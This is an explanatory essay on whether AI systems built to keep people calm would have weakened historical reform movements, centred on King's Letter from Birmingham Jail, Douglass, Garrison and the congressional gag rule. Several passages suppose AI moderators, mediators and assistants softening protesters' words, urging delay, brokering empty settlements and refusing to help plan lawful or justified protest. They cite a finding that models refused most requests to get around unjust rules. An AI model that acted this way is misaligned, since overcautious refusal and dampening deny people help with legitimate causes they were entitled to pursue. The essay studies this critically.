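# Would AI De-escalation Have Weakened Past Moral Reform Movements? Abolition, Suffrage, Labor and Civil Rights as Test Cases

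## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

On April 12, 1963, eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, published an open statement about the protests against racial segregation in their city. Black residents were holding sit-ins at whites-only lunch counters, boycotting downtown shops and marching on city hall. Their leaders were a local minister, Fred Shuttlesworth, and Martin Luther King Jr., who had come from Atlanta to help. All eight clergymen considered themselves opponents of segregation, according to Student Activism's *The Letter That Prompted Letter From Birmingham Jail* (2013). In January, after Governor George Wallace promised "segregation forever", they had urged Alabamians to obey court rulings peacefully.

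In April the clergymen addressed the protests. The *Statement by Alabama Clergymen* (1963) calls the demonstrations "unwise and untimely", praises the police for their calm, and asks Black residents to stop supporting the demonstrations and pursue their rights in the courts and in local negotiations. Birmingham had just elected a new mayor, and the clergymen wanted to give the new city government time to deal with desegregation, as Southern Jewish Life's *Taking a Stand After the “Segregation Forever” Speech* explains.

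Police arrested King that same day for a march that a court had forbidden. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) replied that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". He wrote that moderates preferred a negative peace, meaning the absence of open tension or violence, to a positive peace, meaning the presence of justice, which removes the cause of the conflict.

Opponents of slavery, campaigners for women's votes and striking workers all heard advice to stay calm from people who shared their aims, and software can now give similar advice. The question is how far each reform depended on conflict, and which campaigns an AI system designed to keep people calm would have weakened.

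De-escalation is action meant to lower the intensity of a conflict, whether or not it removes the cause. A calm-optimizing system is an AI system that selects its interventions to lower measured hostility or tension, whatever the conflict is about. It could work in any of three roles:

- A moderator is a person or system that decides what may be said in a shared space, and in what form. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) gives the example of Reddit's AutoModerator, which filters posts and enforces rules automatically.
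- A mediator is a person or system that helps opposed parties reach an agreement without imposing one. AI can already do part of this job: Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, found that AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than novice human mediators did.
- An assistant is an AI system that advises one user, or helps that user write, plan and act. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fill this role.

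### The four campaigns

Britain's organized campaign against slavery began in 1787, when a small group founded a society to abolish the Atlantic slave trade. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts how supporters petitioned Parliament, circulated pamphlets and pictures of plantation life, and boycotted slave-grown sugar, while enslaved people in the colonies resisted. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself, in most of the empire, in 1833. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes how the demands escalated from registering the enslaved population to making slavery milder, then to gradual and finally immediate emancipation. In the United States, activists founded the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1833 to demand immediate emancipation. They lectured, petitioned, published newspapers and helped enslaved people escape.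 Slavery ended there with the Civil War and the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865.

Women in Britain petitioned Parliament for the vote from the 1860s. In 1903 Emmeline Pankhurst and others founded the Women's Social and Political Union, whose members, the suffragettes, heckled politicians, broke windows, set fires and went on hunger strike in prison. Larger suffrage societies kept to lawful methods. Parliament gave the vote to most women over 30 in 1918, and to women on the same terms as men in 1928. American campaigners traced their movement to a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. They combined state-by-state lobbying with parades, illegal voting and, from 1917, pickets at the White House. The states ratified the Nineteenth Amendment in 1920.

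The labor campaign has no single founding date or organization. In the United States it ran from the railroad strikes of 1877 to the factory occupations of 1936 and 1937, when workers stopped production by sitting down inside General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan. Workers demanded the right to form unions and bargain collectively, along with higher pay, shorter hours and safer workplaces. They struck, picketed and boycotted, and some strikes turned into armed fights with company guards, police or troops. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected union organizing and bargaining in most private industry. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a federal minimum wage and required overtime pay.

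The campaign for Black civil rights in the American South demanded free access to the vote and an end to legal segregation. Its organizers brought lawsuits and, starting with the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, also used boycotts, sit-ins and marches. The Birmingham protests lasted from April 3 to May 10, 1963. Hundreds of schoolchildren joined them, and the police used fire hoses against the children. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *African Americans campaign for equal accommodations, Birmingham, Alabama, USA, 1963* gives the campaign five out of six points for achieving its demands. The Civil Rights Act, signed on July 2, 1964, outlawed segregation in businesses such as theaters, restaurants and hotels and banned employment discrimination (National Archives, *Civil Rights Act, July 2, 1964*). The Voting Rights Act followed in 1965.

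### Incivility, disruption, lawbreaking and violence

People who argue about "disruptive" protest often have different acts in mind, such as insults, strikes, illegal voting or arson. They can then mistake an argument against arson for one against boycotts, or a defense of boycotts for a defense of arson.

Incivility is speech or conduct that breaks accepted norms of politeness. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison was uncivil when he denounced the US Constitution as "a covenant with death", but he broke no law and stopped nobody's business by doing so. Incivility is also distinct from denying other people equal standing, which a speaker can do politely. *Beyond Incivility*, by the communication scholar Patricia Rossini, treats incivility as a matter of tone, because removing vulgarity or name-calling leaves the substance of a comment unchanged. She reserves "intolerance" for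 attacks on the rights or worth of a group. One of her examples is the opinion that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, which contains no rude words. In the online comments she studied, incivility tended to accompany reasoned opinions and disagreement, whereas intolerance appeared mostly where nobody was arguing back. A system that scored only tone would therefore flag Garrison's denunciation but not a polite defense of slavery.

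Disruption is action that causes loss or inconvenience by interrupting ordinary life, business or government. It may be lawful or unlawful, violent or nonviolent. A lawful strike is disruptive and can hurt people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* cites the argument that a legal strike by ambulance workers may do more harm than minor vandalism. Nonviolent direct action is disruption that protesters use to force an issue into the open without committing violence themselves. Examples include sit-ins, boycotts and marches.

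A protest can break the law without disrupting anything. Susan B. Anthony voted in Rochester, New York, in 1872, when the law reserved voting for men, and she did so without interrupting the election. Whether a protest breaks the law also depends partly on its opponents. On April 10, 1963, Birmingham officials obtained a court order against marches, pickets and sit-ins by members of the civil rights movement. The order made unlawful even marches that had previously only been unwelcome.

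Violence, in the narrow sense, is physical force that injures people or is likely to, such as John Brown's armed raid on the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, in 1859. Whether property damage counts is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many officials and scholars consider it violence, while some philosophers put it in a separate category and others accept minor, well-targeted damage as nonviolent. It is clearest to call it property damage and judge it separately, particularly for the suffragettes, who did a great deal of it. It also matters who commits the violence, because a single figure for "violence at the protests" would combine the acts of different groups. In Birmingham, for example, some onlookers threw rocks, and the police used clubs, dogs and fire hoses.

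Members of a movement seldom agree about these methods. The radical flank is the part of a movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of its moderates, and who belongs to it depends on the observer's own views. The clergymen thought the Birmingham demonstrations were extreme, but King placed himself between Black residents who had adjusted to segregation and Black nationalists who came close to advocating violence.

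### Three meanings of "depended on"

Saying that a reform depended on conflict can mean that it could not have happened without conflict. That claim of necessity is hard to prove. One comparable place that won the same reform quietly would count heavily against it. Good support would require many independent cases in which the reform was won, all of them through conflict. Abolition shows how scarce independent cases are. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast's introduction to an interview with Brown, history contains only one lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery, whereas an inevitable reform should have produced several. This is evidence that abolition needed a movement, but it doesn't settle whether the movement needed harsh words or defiance.

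Comparing countries does not solve the problem, because the cases are not independent. Brown holds that no country abolished slavery without the British Empire's example or force behind it. He overstates the point, since the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, won their freedom by revolt in the 1790s. But where British pressure did bring about a later abolition, a quiet vote in another country's parliament depended on an earlier fight elsewhere.

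A more modest claim is that conflict brought the reform sooner or carried it further. To test this, historians can compare what the authorities offered before and after the disruption, read what they wrote in private about their reasons, and look at how similar towns with less disruption fared. In September 1962 Birmingham's merchants promised to take down racial signs in their stores. In May 1963, after five weeks of protest, white negotiators agreed to desegregate the large downtown stores' lunch counters, rest rooms, fitting rooms and drinking fountains within 90 days, and to hire Black sales clerks. The difference is consistent with the claim but does not prove it, because the city had elected a new mayor in the meantime and President Kennedy was pressing for a settlement. Kennedy was responding partly to pictures of children being hit with fire hoses, so historians cannot treat his pressure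 as entirely separate from the protests.

The answer also depends on how we measure a protest's success. In *Disruption*, the political scientist Clarissa Rile Hayward argues that the most basic work of disruption is to interrupt privileged people's "motivated ignorance", their interest in not knowing, rather than to win their sympathy. If she is right, a protest can succeed even if it loses popularity, so polls alone are not enough to judge it.

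Conflict may also have been one of several routes to the same result, alongside lawsuits, elections, economic change or war. The clergymen assumed something like this when they recommended the courts and negotiation. Supporting the claim requires evidence that another route was open at the time to the people who needed it, and that it had enough force to produce the result. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954, but nine years later the Birmingham protesters were still asking for a committee to draw up a timetable for desegregating theirs. This is evidence against the courts alone as a quick route, though not against the courts combined with something else.

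The harm an AI system could do depends on the role conflict played in the reform. If conflict was necessary, a system that removed it would have prevented the reform. If conflict brought reform sooner, removing it would have delayed the reform or narrowed its terms. That harm can still be enormous, since Britain's act of 1833 covered roughly 800,000 enslaved people. If there were other routes to reform, the harm depends largely on whether the campaigners could have switched to one of them.

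### How a system could dampen a campaign

Dampening a campaign means reducing its reach, delaying it, or lowering the pressure it puts on its opponents. The term is neutral, since a system that dampened a lynch mob would do good, and one that talked organizers out of a disastrous tactic might help their cause. A system optimized for calm could dampen a campaign in four ways.

AI de-escalation could soften or remove a campaign's words. A moderator might delete an angry pamphlet, or an assistant might rewrite it until it offended nobody. The people involved may welcome the softening. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 university students worked through a scripted disagreement with an AI mediator and felt that it softened the dispute and made it easier to concede. That suits classmates who have a project to finish,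 but it less clearly benefits the weaker side in a political conflict.

An AI could urge delay, as the clergymen did. This is not always bad advice, and campaigners sometimes choose to delay themselves. King's organization had put off the Birmingham protests twice that spring, first for the mayoral election and then for the run-off, so that the demonstrations would not cloud the issues.

An AI mediator could broker an early settlement. In September 1962, Birmingham merchants promised to remove segregation signs from their stores, and Shuttlesworth's organization suspended its demonstrations in return. By King's account, a few signs came down and then went back up, and the rest were never removed. A mediator that judged success by whether the demonstrations stopped would have counted the settlement as a success that September.

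Finally, an assistant could refuse to help plan a sit-in because sit-ins break the law. Today's models often refuse in comparable cases. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models turned down 75.4% of requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception.

No such system existed in 1787 or 1963, so the test is counterfactual. We add an imagined system to a real campaign, keep the rest of the history the same as far as possible, and consider what would have changed. Brown is wary of such exercises and says there is "no way to know" how an altered history would have played out. Yet he also judges that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without British pressure. A historian can often say which way a change would have pushed events, but is much less certain about how far.

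The result also depends on how one specifies the system. If it had operated in Birmingham and counted only open confrontation over a single month, it would have given the same advice as the clergymen. If it had also counted the bombings of Black homes and churches, it would have rated the city as violent before anyone marched. King said Birmingham had more unsolved bombings of this kind than any other American city. It matters whether the system advised only the protesters or also the police commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, who ordered the hoses turned on the children. The result also depends on whether the system could delete a leaflet or only suggest a milder one, and whether one organizer or the whole city used it.

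## What was King's case against moderates who preferred order?

The clergymen who urged calm in Birmingham had recently taken a risk themselves. In a January appeal, they criticized Wallace's threat to defy court orders. The historian Robert Westbrook writes in *MLK's manifesto* (2013) that such positions angered committed segregationists, some of whom made death threats. The clergymen had argued in the appeal that citizens may test a law in court or change it through the legislature but may not ignore it. In April they applied the same rule to the demonstrators, who were defying a court order.

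The clergymen's April statement, reprinted in Dallas Baptist University's *A Call for Unity*, acknowledged the "natural impatience" of people whose hopes were slow to come true. The clergymen objected to outsiders leading some of the demonstrations and wanted local citizens, white and Black, to negotiate instead. They added that actions which "incite to hatred and violence, however technically peaceful," had not helped solve the city's problems.

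The advice sounded reasonable. Albert Boutwell, a milder segregationist, had just beaten Connor in the mayoral election. The Kennedy administration and many of Birmingham's Black leaders were also urging patience. The campaign was short of volunteers, and King's previous one, in Albany, Georgia, had done little to reduce segregation there. Only 41 percent of Americans had a positive view of King in 1963, according to Jacobin's *When King Was Dangerous* (2019).

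King replied that Birmingham had already tried negotiation. A nonviolent campaign, he wrote, has four steps: collecting facts to determine whether an injustice exists, negotiation, self-purification, and direct action. In Birmingham, the facts included unjust treatment in the courts and the unsolved bombings. During negotiations, merchants promised to remove their racial signs, but they broke that promise. For self-purification, volunteers attended workshops where they asked themselves whether they could endure jail and take blows without hitting back. The organizers timed the direct action for Easter, the main shopping season apart from Christmas, so that a boycott would hurt the stores.

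Negotiation was the second step of King's campaign and the purpose of the fourth, direct action. King told the clergymen that they were right to call for negotiation, and that the campaign aimed to create a crisis that would "inevitably open the door to negotiation". He disagreed with them about what makes the stronger side negotiate and keep its word. If he was right, a mediator who arrives before the weaker side has any leverage will probably get only promises like those the merchants broke.

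King's argument against the moderates has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tension already exists, because the injustice does.
2. People who benefit from an injustice seldom give it up unless others press them.
3. Tension that comes into the open forces those people to negotiate.
4. Therefore, whoever keeps the tension hidden prolongs the injustice.

### Does protest create the tension?

King wrote that protesters "merely bring to the surface the hidden tension that is already alive", and compared injustice to a boil that heals only when exposed to air and light. Yet in the same letter he wrote that direct action seeks to "foster such a tension" that a community has to confront the issue. Seven years earlier, in *Non-Violent Procedures to Inter-Racial Harmony*, King (1956) had traced the crisis partly to Black Americans' new self-respect and said there would be no crisis if they patiently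 accepted injustice. A critic could fairly conclude that protest produced open hostility where there had been little.

King's statements fit together if "tension" has two meanings. Johan Galtung's *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969) defines conflict as an incompatibility of goals, whatever the parties feel or do about it. In that sense, a Black family that wanted to eat at a lunch counter and an owner who refused to serve them were in conflict before anyone sat down in protest. The sit-in turned that conflict into a confrontation. Any agitator can claim to be revealing hidden tension. King's first step, collecting the facts, offers some protection against false claims, because outsiders could check the bombings and the voter rolls.

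The clergymen's charge that peaceful protest causes violence is harder to answer. King asked whether they would also condemn a robbed man because his money had led to the robbery. He added that, according to the federal courts, it is wrong to ask people to stop seeking their constitutional rights because doing so may provoke violence. The robbery comparison is imperfect because a robbed man does not hope to be robbed. Westbrook writes that the Birmingham organizers were confident they could provoke Connor into public brutality, which would win over hesitant liberals.

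King was right about who was to blame, since Connor could have stuck to orderly arrests, as Laurie Pritchett, the police chief in Albany, had done. Whether a protest is wise is a separate question that depends partly on who could get hurt. The adult volunteers had prepared themselves to be hit, but some of the children who marched in May were as young as six, and reprisals can hurt people who never volunteered.

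### Do privileged groups give way without pressure?

King wrote that "privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily," citing the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr's view that groups tend to be more immoral than individuals. He then went further, writing that the oppressor "never" gives freedom voluntarily. That seems too strong given his own letter, in which he commended Alabama's Catholic leaders for integrating Spring Hill College and Earl Stallings, one of the eight clergymen, for welcoming Black worshippers to his church.

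The claim with "seldom" is more plausible, but it does not show that campaigners should take to the streets. King wrote that civil rights had made no gain without "determined legal and nonviolent pressure". The clergymen recommended lawsuits, which are a form of legal pressure. King's case against relying on courts and elections rests on facts about Alabama. Officials obstructed Black voters so thoroughly that some counties with Black majorities had no registered Black voters, and Boutwell, though gentle, wanted to keep segregation. Where aggrieved people can vote and officials obey the courts, the premise supports disruption much less.

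Pressure can also work without changing anyone's beliefs. Westbrook draws on the historian David Chappell, who found that King divided white southerners into three groups. Some would fight for segregation, and a tiny minority would help undermine it. A much larger middle group favored segregation but would rather see it end than take personal risks to defend it. Boycotts and bad headlines gave that group a reason to settle.

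### Does exposure force negotiation?

This premise is the weakest as King stated it, because of the word "inevitably". In Albany, Pritchett stayed calm, arranged extra jail space in advance and gave reporters no police brutality to cover, and segregation survived largely intact. The political theorist Alexander Livingston, in *Power for the Powerless*, describes a different failure in Chicago in 1966. Marchers against poverty and slum housing met the same white rage as in the South, but their treatment did not cause the same moral outrage. By then two-thirds of Americans had a negative view of King, according to Jacobin.

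Exposure seems to work when someone with the power to settle keeps losing money, votes or reputation while the conflict lasts. Birmingham's merchants stood to lose Easter trade, and Kennedy worried about the country's image abroad. In Albany, the officials' calm weakened the campaign. King partly recognized this problem when he wrote that Pritchett, Albany's police chief, and the Birmingham police had used "the moral means of nonviolence to maintain the immoral end of racial injustice". An AI de-escalation system that advised only the police could have weakened a campaign in a similar way, even if it changed nothing the protesters wrote.

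### Did the moderates prolong the injustice?

Discouraging a protest prolongs an injustice only if the protest would have shortened it and no other available method would have worked as fast. Moderates often assume that injustice will end with time. King quoted a white Texan who wrote to him that Black people would receive equal rights eventually, but that King might be "in too great a religious hurry". King answered that "time itself is neutral" and helps whichever side uses it. His own postponements for the mayoral election are consistent with this, because the organizers tied each delay to a date and then acted, while the clergymen named no date.

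King wrote that he had "almost reached" the conclusion that the white moderate was a greater obstacle than the Ku Klux Klan. The later conduct of the eight clergymen, as Dallas Baptist University describes it, supports that judgment only in some cases. Charles Carpenter, an Episcopal bishop, had opposed integration within his diocese and in 1965 worked against the Selma to Montgomery march. Joseph Durick, a Catholic bishop, became an outspoken advocate of integration. Segregationists forced Edward Ramage, a Presbyterian, out of his pastorate in 1965.

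The businessmen who eventually negotiated a settlement in Birmingham were also moderates, so the campaign needed the kind of people King was criticizing. That gave him a practical reason to focus on moderates, who were more likely than Klansmen to respond.

### Who decides that a cause is just?

Wallace also thought he was resisting an unjust law, and he could have borrowed much of King's argument. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization, accepts civil disobedience in exceptional circumstances but warns that it threatens the rule of law and that people need to be very careful in judging when it is justified.

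King offered several tests of an unjust law, and Westbrook thinks he did so deliberately, so that readers could choose the one they found convincing. By two of these tests, a law is unjust if it conflicts with the law of God or degrades human personality. They help only readers who already share King's theology or his view of what segregation does to people. Two others are easier to check. A law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority but does not obey it, or if the minority had no vote in making it. A law can also be fair as written but unjust in use, as when officials used a parade-permit rule to protect segregation.

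Wallace's defiance fails the voting test, since white Alabamians could vote and the rulings he opposed applied to everyone. Enslaved people pass it, as do women before they won the vote. The test provides less support for the American strikers of the 1930s, many of whom could vote, so a defense of their lawbreaking has to rest on other grounds.

### The limits King set

King defended breaking only unjust laws, and wrote that anyone who does so must act "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". He ruled out violence and held that the means must be as pure as the ends. In his 1956 address he said that a nonviolent resister attacks the injustice rather than the person, and gives up hatred as well as force. Accepting jail expresses respect for law as such. It also makes protest a hardship for the protester, which should discourage frivolous causes, although a sincere segregationist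 might accept jail too.

Some of King's examples break these limits. He called the Boston Tea Party "a massive act of civil disobedience", but the participants destroyed the tea at night, many in disguise, and did not offer themselves for punishment. He wrote that he would have aided Jews in Hitler's Germany, which would usually have required secrecy. The limits seem to suit a society in which publicity helps the protester. A strict rule of openness would have forbidden hiding people who had escaped slavery.

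### King's later theory of power

Many readers know King's views on disobedience only from the letter, and Livingston argues that its fame obscured his later views. The letter drew little notice at first, but many publications reprinted it after the March on Washington in August 1963. Legal scholars and philosophers then reworked its argument to show that civil disobedience was compatible with the Constitution. The most influential of them, John Rawls, gave a paper in 1966 that treated civil disobedience as a form of public speech in which a minority asks the majority to reconsider a law. He assumed a "reasonably just" society, and later wrote that such disobedience may warn the majority but is "not itself a threat".

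By then King doubted that the United States was nearly just, or that its white majority would respond to appeals to conscience alone. In a 1966 report to his organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, he wrote that the southern campaigns had needed only "potential power" to rouse the public, but that confronting the property and political interests behind northern slums required "actual power". His example of actual power was an airline strike that summer, in which about 35,000 machinists stopped work at five major carriers for 43 days and won a substantial raise.

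King planned to put the idea into practice in the Poor People's Campaign of 1968, with sit-ins at the Department of Labor, factory blockades and school boycotts. Protesters would "so tie that town up" that Washington could not function, forcing the government to spend billions of dollars on jobs, housing and poverty relief. An assassin killed him before the campaign reached the capital.

King still rejected violence and still asked protesters to accept legal punishment, because Black Americans would later have to share power with the people they were now coercing. Livingston regards the later theory as a development of King's earlier thinking rather than a sharp break from it, and the Easter boycott of 1963 was already coercive. Even so, an AI assistant's behavior could depend on which version of King its developer has in mind. An assistant that followed Rawls's reading might help plan a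 symbolic sit-in but refuse to help shut down a city, a tactic King had come to think necessary.

### Negative and positive peace

The phrase "negative peace" is older than the letter. The social reformer Jane Addams probably used it first, in a 1907 book, according to George Washington University. In *When Peace Becomes Obnoxious*, a sermon given during the Montgomery bus boycott, King (1956) recalled a man who complained that the boycott was destroying good race relations. King agreed that there was more tension, but said that even without the tension "we still wouldn't have positive peace". He said that there would be peace if Black people accepted exploitation, but it would be an obnoxious peace.

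Galtung gave the two terms a technical meaning. In 1964 he had described positive peace as "the integration of human society", according to TRANSCEND, a peace organization he later founded. The peace researcher Herman Schmid criticized this approach, and Galtung came to agree that it treated the parties to a conflict as too equal. His 1969 definition begins with violence, meaning whatever makes people's lives fall short of what existing knowledge and resources allow. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century would not count as violence, because it was probably unavoidable, but the same death today would.

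Galtung then distinguished personal violence, which somebody commits, from structural violence, which has no identifiable culprit and takes the form of unequal power and life chances. He defined negative peace as the absence of personal violence and positive peace, which he also called social justice, as the absence of structural violence.

King used "negative peace" to mean the absence of tension, whereas Galtung meant the absence of violence. A city can have one without the other. Before the demonstrations, Birmingham had few open confrontations, but the bombings meant it lacked negative peace in Galtung's sense.

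Galtung also valued negative peace more than King's phrase suggests. He warned that researchers who attend only to personal violence easily come to accept "law and order" societies, and that those who attend only to justice may come to accept personal violence, which tends to breed more of it. He declined to rank the two goals, but he did prefer different methods for different conflicts. He thought that bringing the parties together suits equals, and that exploited groups usually do better with polarization.

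### From moderates to filters

In *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse*, Jurgens, Chandrasekharan and Hemphill (2019) made an early comparison between King's moderates and software. Natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops programs to analyze and produce text, had addressed online abuse largely by sorting posts into acceptable and unacceptable. After quoting King on negative peace, they wrote that a field that did only this "risks being the same kind of obstacle as the white moderate". They wanted the field to aim for "equitable participation" instead.

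They suggested drawing on three ideas of justice. Social justice would start from what members of a community should be able to do, such as express emotion, instead of an ever-growing list of prohibitions. Restorative justice would let victims and offenders decide together how to repair the harm. Procedural justice would require a system to explain why a post broke the rules. They argued for these changes in a position paper and did not test them.

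The comparison holds where both the moderate and the filter judge an act by its form and ignore its cause. King complained that the clergymen deplored the demonstrations but did not show similar concern for the conditions behind them. A filter that examines one post at a time has no information about those conditions. It can also miss polite abuse, such as telling a victim "your situation isn't that bad", an example from Jurgens and colleagues. A filter that matched only words would flag King's letter, because he quoted a racial slur to show how white people addressed Black men.

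The comparison fails on power, because the clergymen could only give advice. King could answer them because they signed and published it. A filter can remove a post without giving a reason, which makes it more like the court order against the marches. Moderates can also change their minds, as Durick did, whereas a filter applies the same rule until its owners change it. But much of what a filter removes is harassment, which falls more often on members of underrepresented groups and can drive them out of a discussion. Deleting a rape threat can serve positive peace by helping the target keep taking part.

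King was also defending marches and boycotts, not rudeness. He asked protesters to act "lovingly", so a filter that deleted only insults would not have affected most of his campaign. Software that gives advice is closer to the moderates he criticized. Jurgens and colleagues recommend tools that predict when a conversation will turn abusive, and tools that suggest milder wording to people who meant no offense. Such tools are useful for careless remarks, but if a similar tool advised organizers to soften a demand or wait for a better moment, it would give the clergymen's advice to every campaign that used it.

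## Did the abolition of slavery depend on harsh language and defiance?

Frederick Douglass answered advice like the clergymen's 111 years before King did. Douglass had escaped from slavery in Maryland and become the best-known Black speaker in the United States. On July 5, 1852, he spoke to a mostly white audience in Rochester, New York, where the local Ladies' Anti-Slavery Society had invited him. In that speech, *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, he imagined a listener objecting that abolitionists would be more successful if they would "argue more, and denounce less".

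Douglass replied that there was nothing left to argue because his listeners already accepted the premises. Southern laws conceded that the slave was a human being. Virginia had seventy-two crimes that carried the death penalty for a Black man and only two that did for a white man, and legislators do not write criminal codes for creatures they think incapable of right and wrong. Southern states also banned teaching enslaved people to read, while no state had such a law about cattle. His listeners also accepted that people own their own bodies, since they were celebrating a declaration that said so. More proof would not move them. He said the nation's conscience had to be roused, and for that "it is not light that is needed, but fire".

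Fusfield (1998), in *Scorching Irony, Not Convincing Argument, Is Needed*, reads this as distinguishing between working out what is true and getting people to act on what they already accept. He also points out that Douglass made arguments while saying he would not. The point about Virginia's laws is an argument, and later in the speech Douglass rebutted the claim that the Constitution protected slavery. Fusfield mainly worries that either side can dismiss its opponents as too absurd to answer. In his modern example, defenders of American drug policy could brush aside the case for decriminalization without replying to it.

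Douglass also overstated how widely people accepted that slavery was wrong. He said that every man knows slavery is wrong "for him". A slaveholder could agree that it would be wrong to enslave him and still think slavery right for Black people, and by 1852 many white Southerners were defending it as a positive good. Douglass's claim fits his audience better, since many Northerners disliked slavery but tolerated it.

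Douglass praised the American founders and called the Constitution a "glorious liberty document". Terrill (2003), in *Irony, Silence, and Time*, shows how he also used the founders as a precedent, because they had petitioned Britain respectfully, met with indifference, and only then rebelled. His language was severe when he contrasted their ideals with the slave trade, and an AI built to keep people calm would most likely have softened that part.

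### Garrison's defense of severity

William Lloyd Garrison defended harsh language in the first issue of his newspaper, the *Liberator*, on January 1, 1831. In *Letter from William Lloyd Garrison to the Public*, he acknowledged that many people objected to his severity, but answered that nobody tells a man whose house is on fire to give a moderate alarm. The comparison justifies urgency better than it justifies insults, because a man whose house is on fire wants his neighbors to help.

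Critics had also charged that Garrison's invective was delaying emancipation. In the first issue of his new paper, he could offer little more than a denial and a prediction that posterity would prove him right. He explained that he set out to change Northern opinion first because, on a lecture tour, he had found more stubborn prejudice and deeper apathy in the free states, particularly New England, than among slave owners.

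Garrison was harsh only in his language. A week later he discussed a pamphlet by David Walker, a Black Bostonian who had defended violent resistance to slavery. In *Immediate Abolition*, Garrison rejected the idea that a good end justifies wicked means.

### How suppression widened the American campaign

In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society set out to mail 175,000 items to the South, according to Providence College's *The Gag Rule and the Politics of Slavery* (2023). The society hoped to convert slaveholders by appealing to their consciences. The first big shipment reached Charleston, South Carolina, on July 29. The historian Richard John recounts on BackStory that a small group forced open a post office window with a crowbar that night and took the mail sacks. The next night they burned the tracts, along with effigies of three leading abolitionists, before a crowd of 2,000, about a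 seventh of the city's white population.

Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, let Southern postmasters withhold the rest. According to Time, he told the Charleston postmaster that officials had an obligation to the laws but "a higher one to the communities in which we live". President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban "incendiary" mail and complained that the abolitionists were destroying the country's harmony and peace.

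*The Post-Office Controversy*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints the debate that followed. Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina opposed Jackson's ban because if Congress could decide which papers were incendiary, it could also decide which were not and force the South to accept them. He wanted federal postmasters to enforce each state's own bans. Representative Hiland Hall of Vermont answered that under this plan Massachusetts could ban writings from Georgia, and a single postmaster would be censoring the press in secret. Congress passed neither version, but many later postmasters general allowed the censorship to continue.

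The mailings failed to persuade slaveholders. Jenkins and Stewart (2003) write in *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics* that Southern leaders took them as a call for slave revolt and demanded that Northern states outlaw antislavery societies. Northerners refused. Most cared little about the liberties of Black people, but they did care about free speech and assembly for whites.

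The society then turned to Congress, which had clear authority over slavery in the District of Columbia. Petitions were a polite form of pressure. The National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery* describes petitioners writing "respectfully" and "earnestly praying". The petitions also disrupted the House, partly by accident. The House took petitions state by state, starting in the north, so quarrels over the antislavery ones used up time that Southern members wanted for their own constituents.

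James Henry Hammond of South Carolina moved that the House refuse even to receive petitions about slavery. Vice President Martin Van Buren wanted to keep the Democratic Party united across North and South, so he backed a compromise by Henry Pinckney, another South Carolinian. Under Pinckney's rule, known as the gag rule, the House would set aside every such petition without printing it, referring it to a committee or acting on it further. The House passed the rule by 117 votes to 68 in May 1836. Pinckney's committee justified it as "restoring tranquility to the public mind". The gag rule was de-escalation in a pure form, since it aimed to quiet the conflict and left slavery as it was.

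The House gag rule on antislavery petitions did not quiet the conflict. Jenkins and Stewart report thousands of later petitions with hundreds of thousands of signatures. The House renewed the rule and made it stricter in 1840. Former president John Quincy Adams led the opposition, even though he told the House that he did not favor abolishing slavery in the District of Columbia. James Birney, a former Kentucky slaveholder turned abolitionist, had written in 1835 that the contest had become one for "freedom for the white" as well, and many Northerners came to agree. In *Causal inference and American political development*, Jenkins and Stewart (2019) find that by 1844 popular pressure had pushed many Northern Democrats who had supported the rule to vote for its repeal.

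Mob attacks on abolitionists also drew some people to their cause. Crowds in the North broke up abolitionist meetings, and in 1837 a mob killed the editor Elijah Lovejoy in Alton, Illinois. These mobs also used disruption, in defense of an unjust cause. Gerrit Smith, a wealthy New York landowner, joined the abolitionists after a mob attacked their meeting in Utica, and he later helped pay for John Brown's raid.

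It is harder to say how much of the movement's growth came from suppression. The society was already growing quickly before the gag rule, with money from the New York merchant Arthur Tappan and his brother Lewis. It had more than 400 chapters in 1835, 1,350 in 1838 and over 2,000 in 1840. Some of the people who joined the fight over petitions did not want abolition, and repealing the gag rule did not free any enslaved people.

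It is also unclear how much Garrison's tone contributed. Southern leaders objected to the subject itself. A South Carolina newspaper declared that slavery "is not and shall not be open for discussion", and the House gagged respectful petitions along with rude ones. Milder wording would probably not have satisfied Hammond or Calhoun. But Hammond spent the opening third of one speech on the history of Garrison's movement, so its reputation may have affected how Southerners read even a polite petition.

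### Britain's petitions, boycott and revolt

British abolitionists generally used milder language than Garrison, and for a long time they asked for less. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* describes Ottobah Cugoano, a formerly enslaved writer in London, as an outlier in the early movement because he wanted to end slavery itself as well as the slave trade.

After the House of Commons voted down a bill against the slave trade in 1791, supporters organized a sugar boycott. Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's chief organizer, estimated that 300,000 people gave up sugar. In 1792 petitions arrived from all over the country, and the Commons voted to end the trade, but only after Henry Dundas, a government minister, inserted the word "gradually". The House of Lords let the measure lapse. Historians still dispute whether Dundas saved the proposal or blocked it. War with France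 and fear of revolution then stalled the campaign, and the trade continued for another fifteen years.

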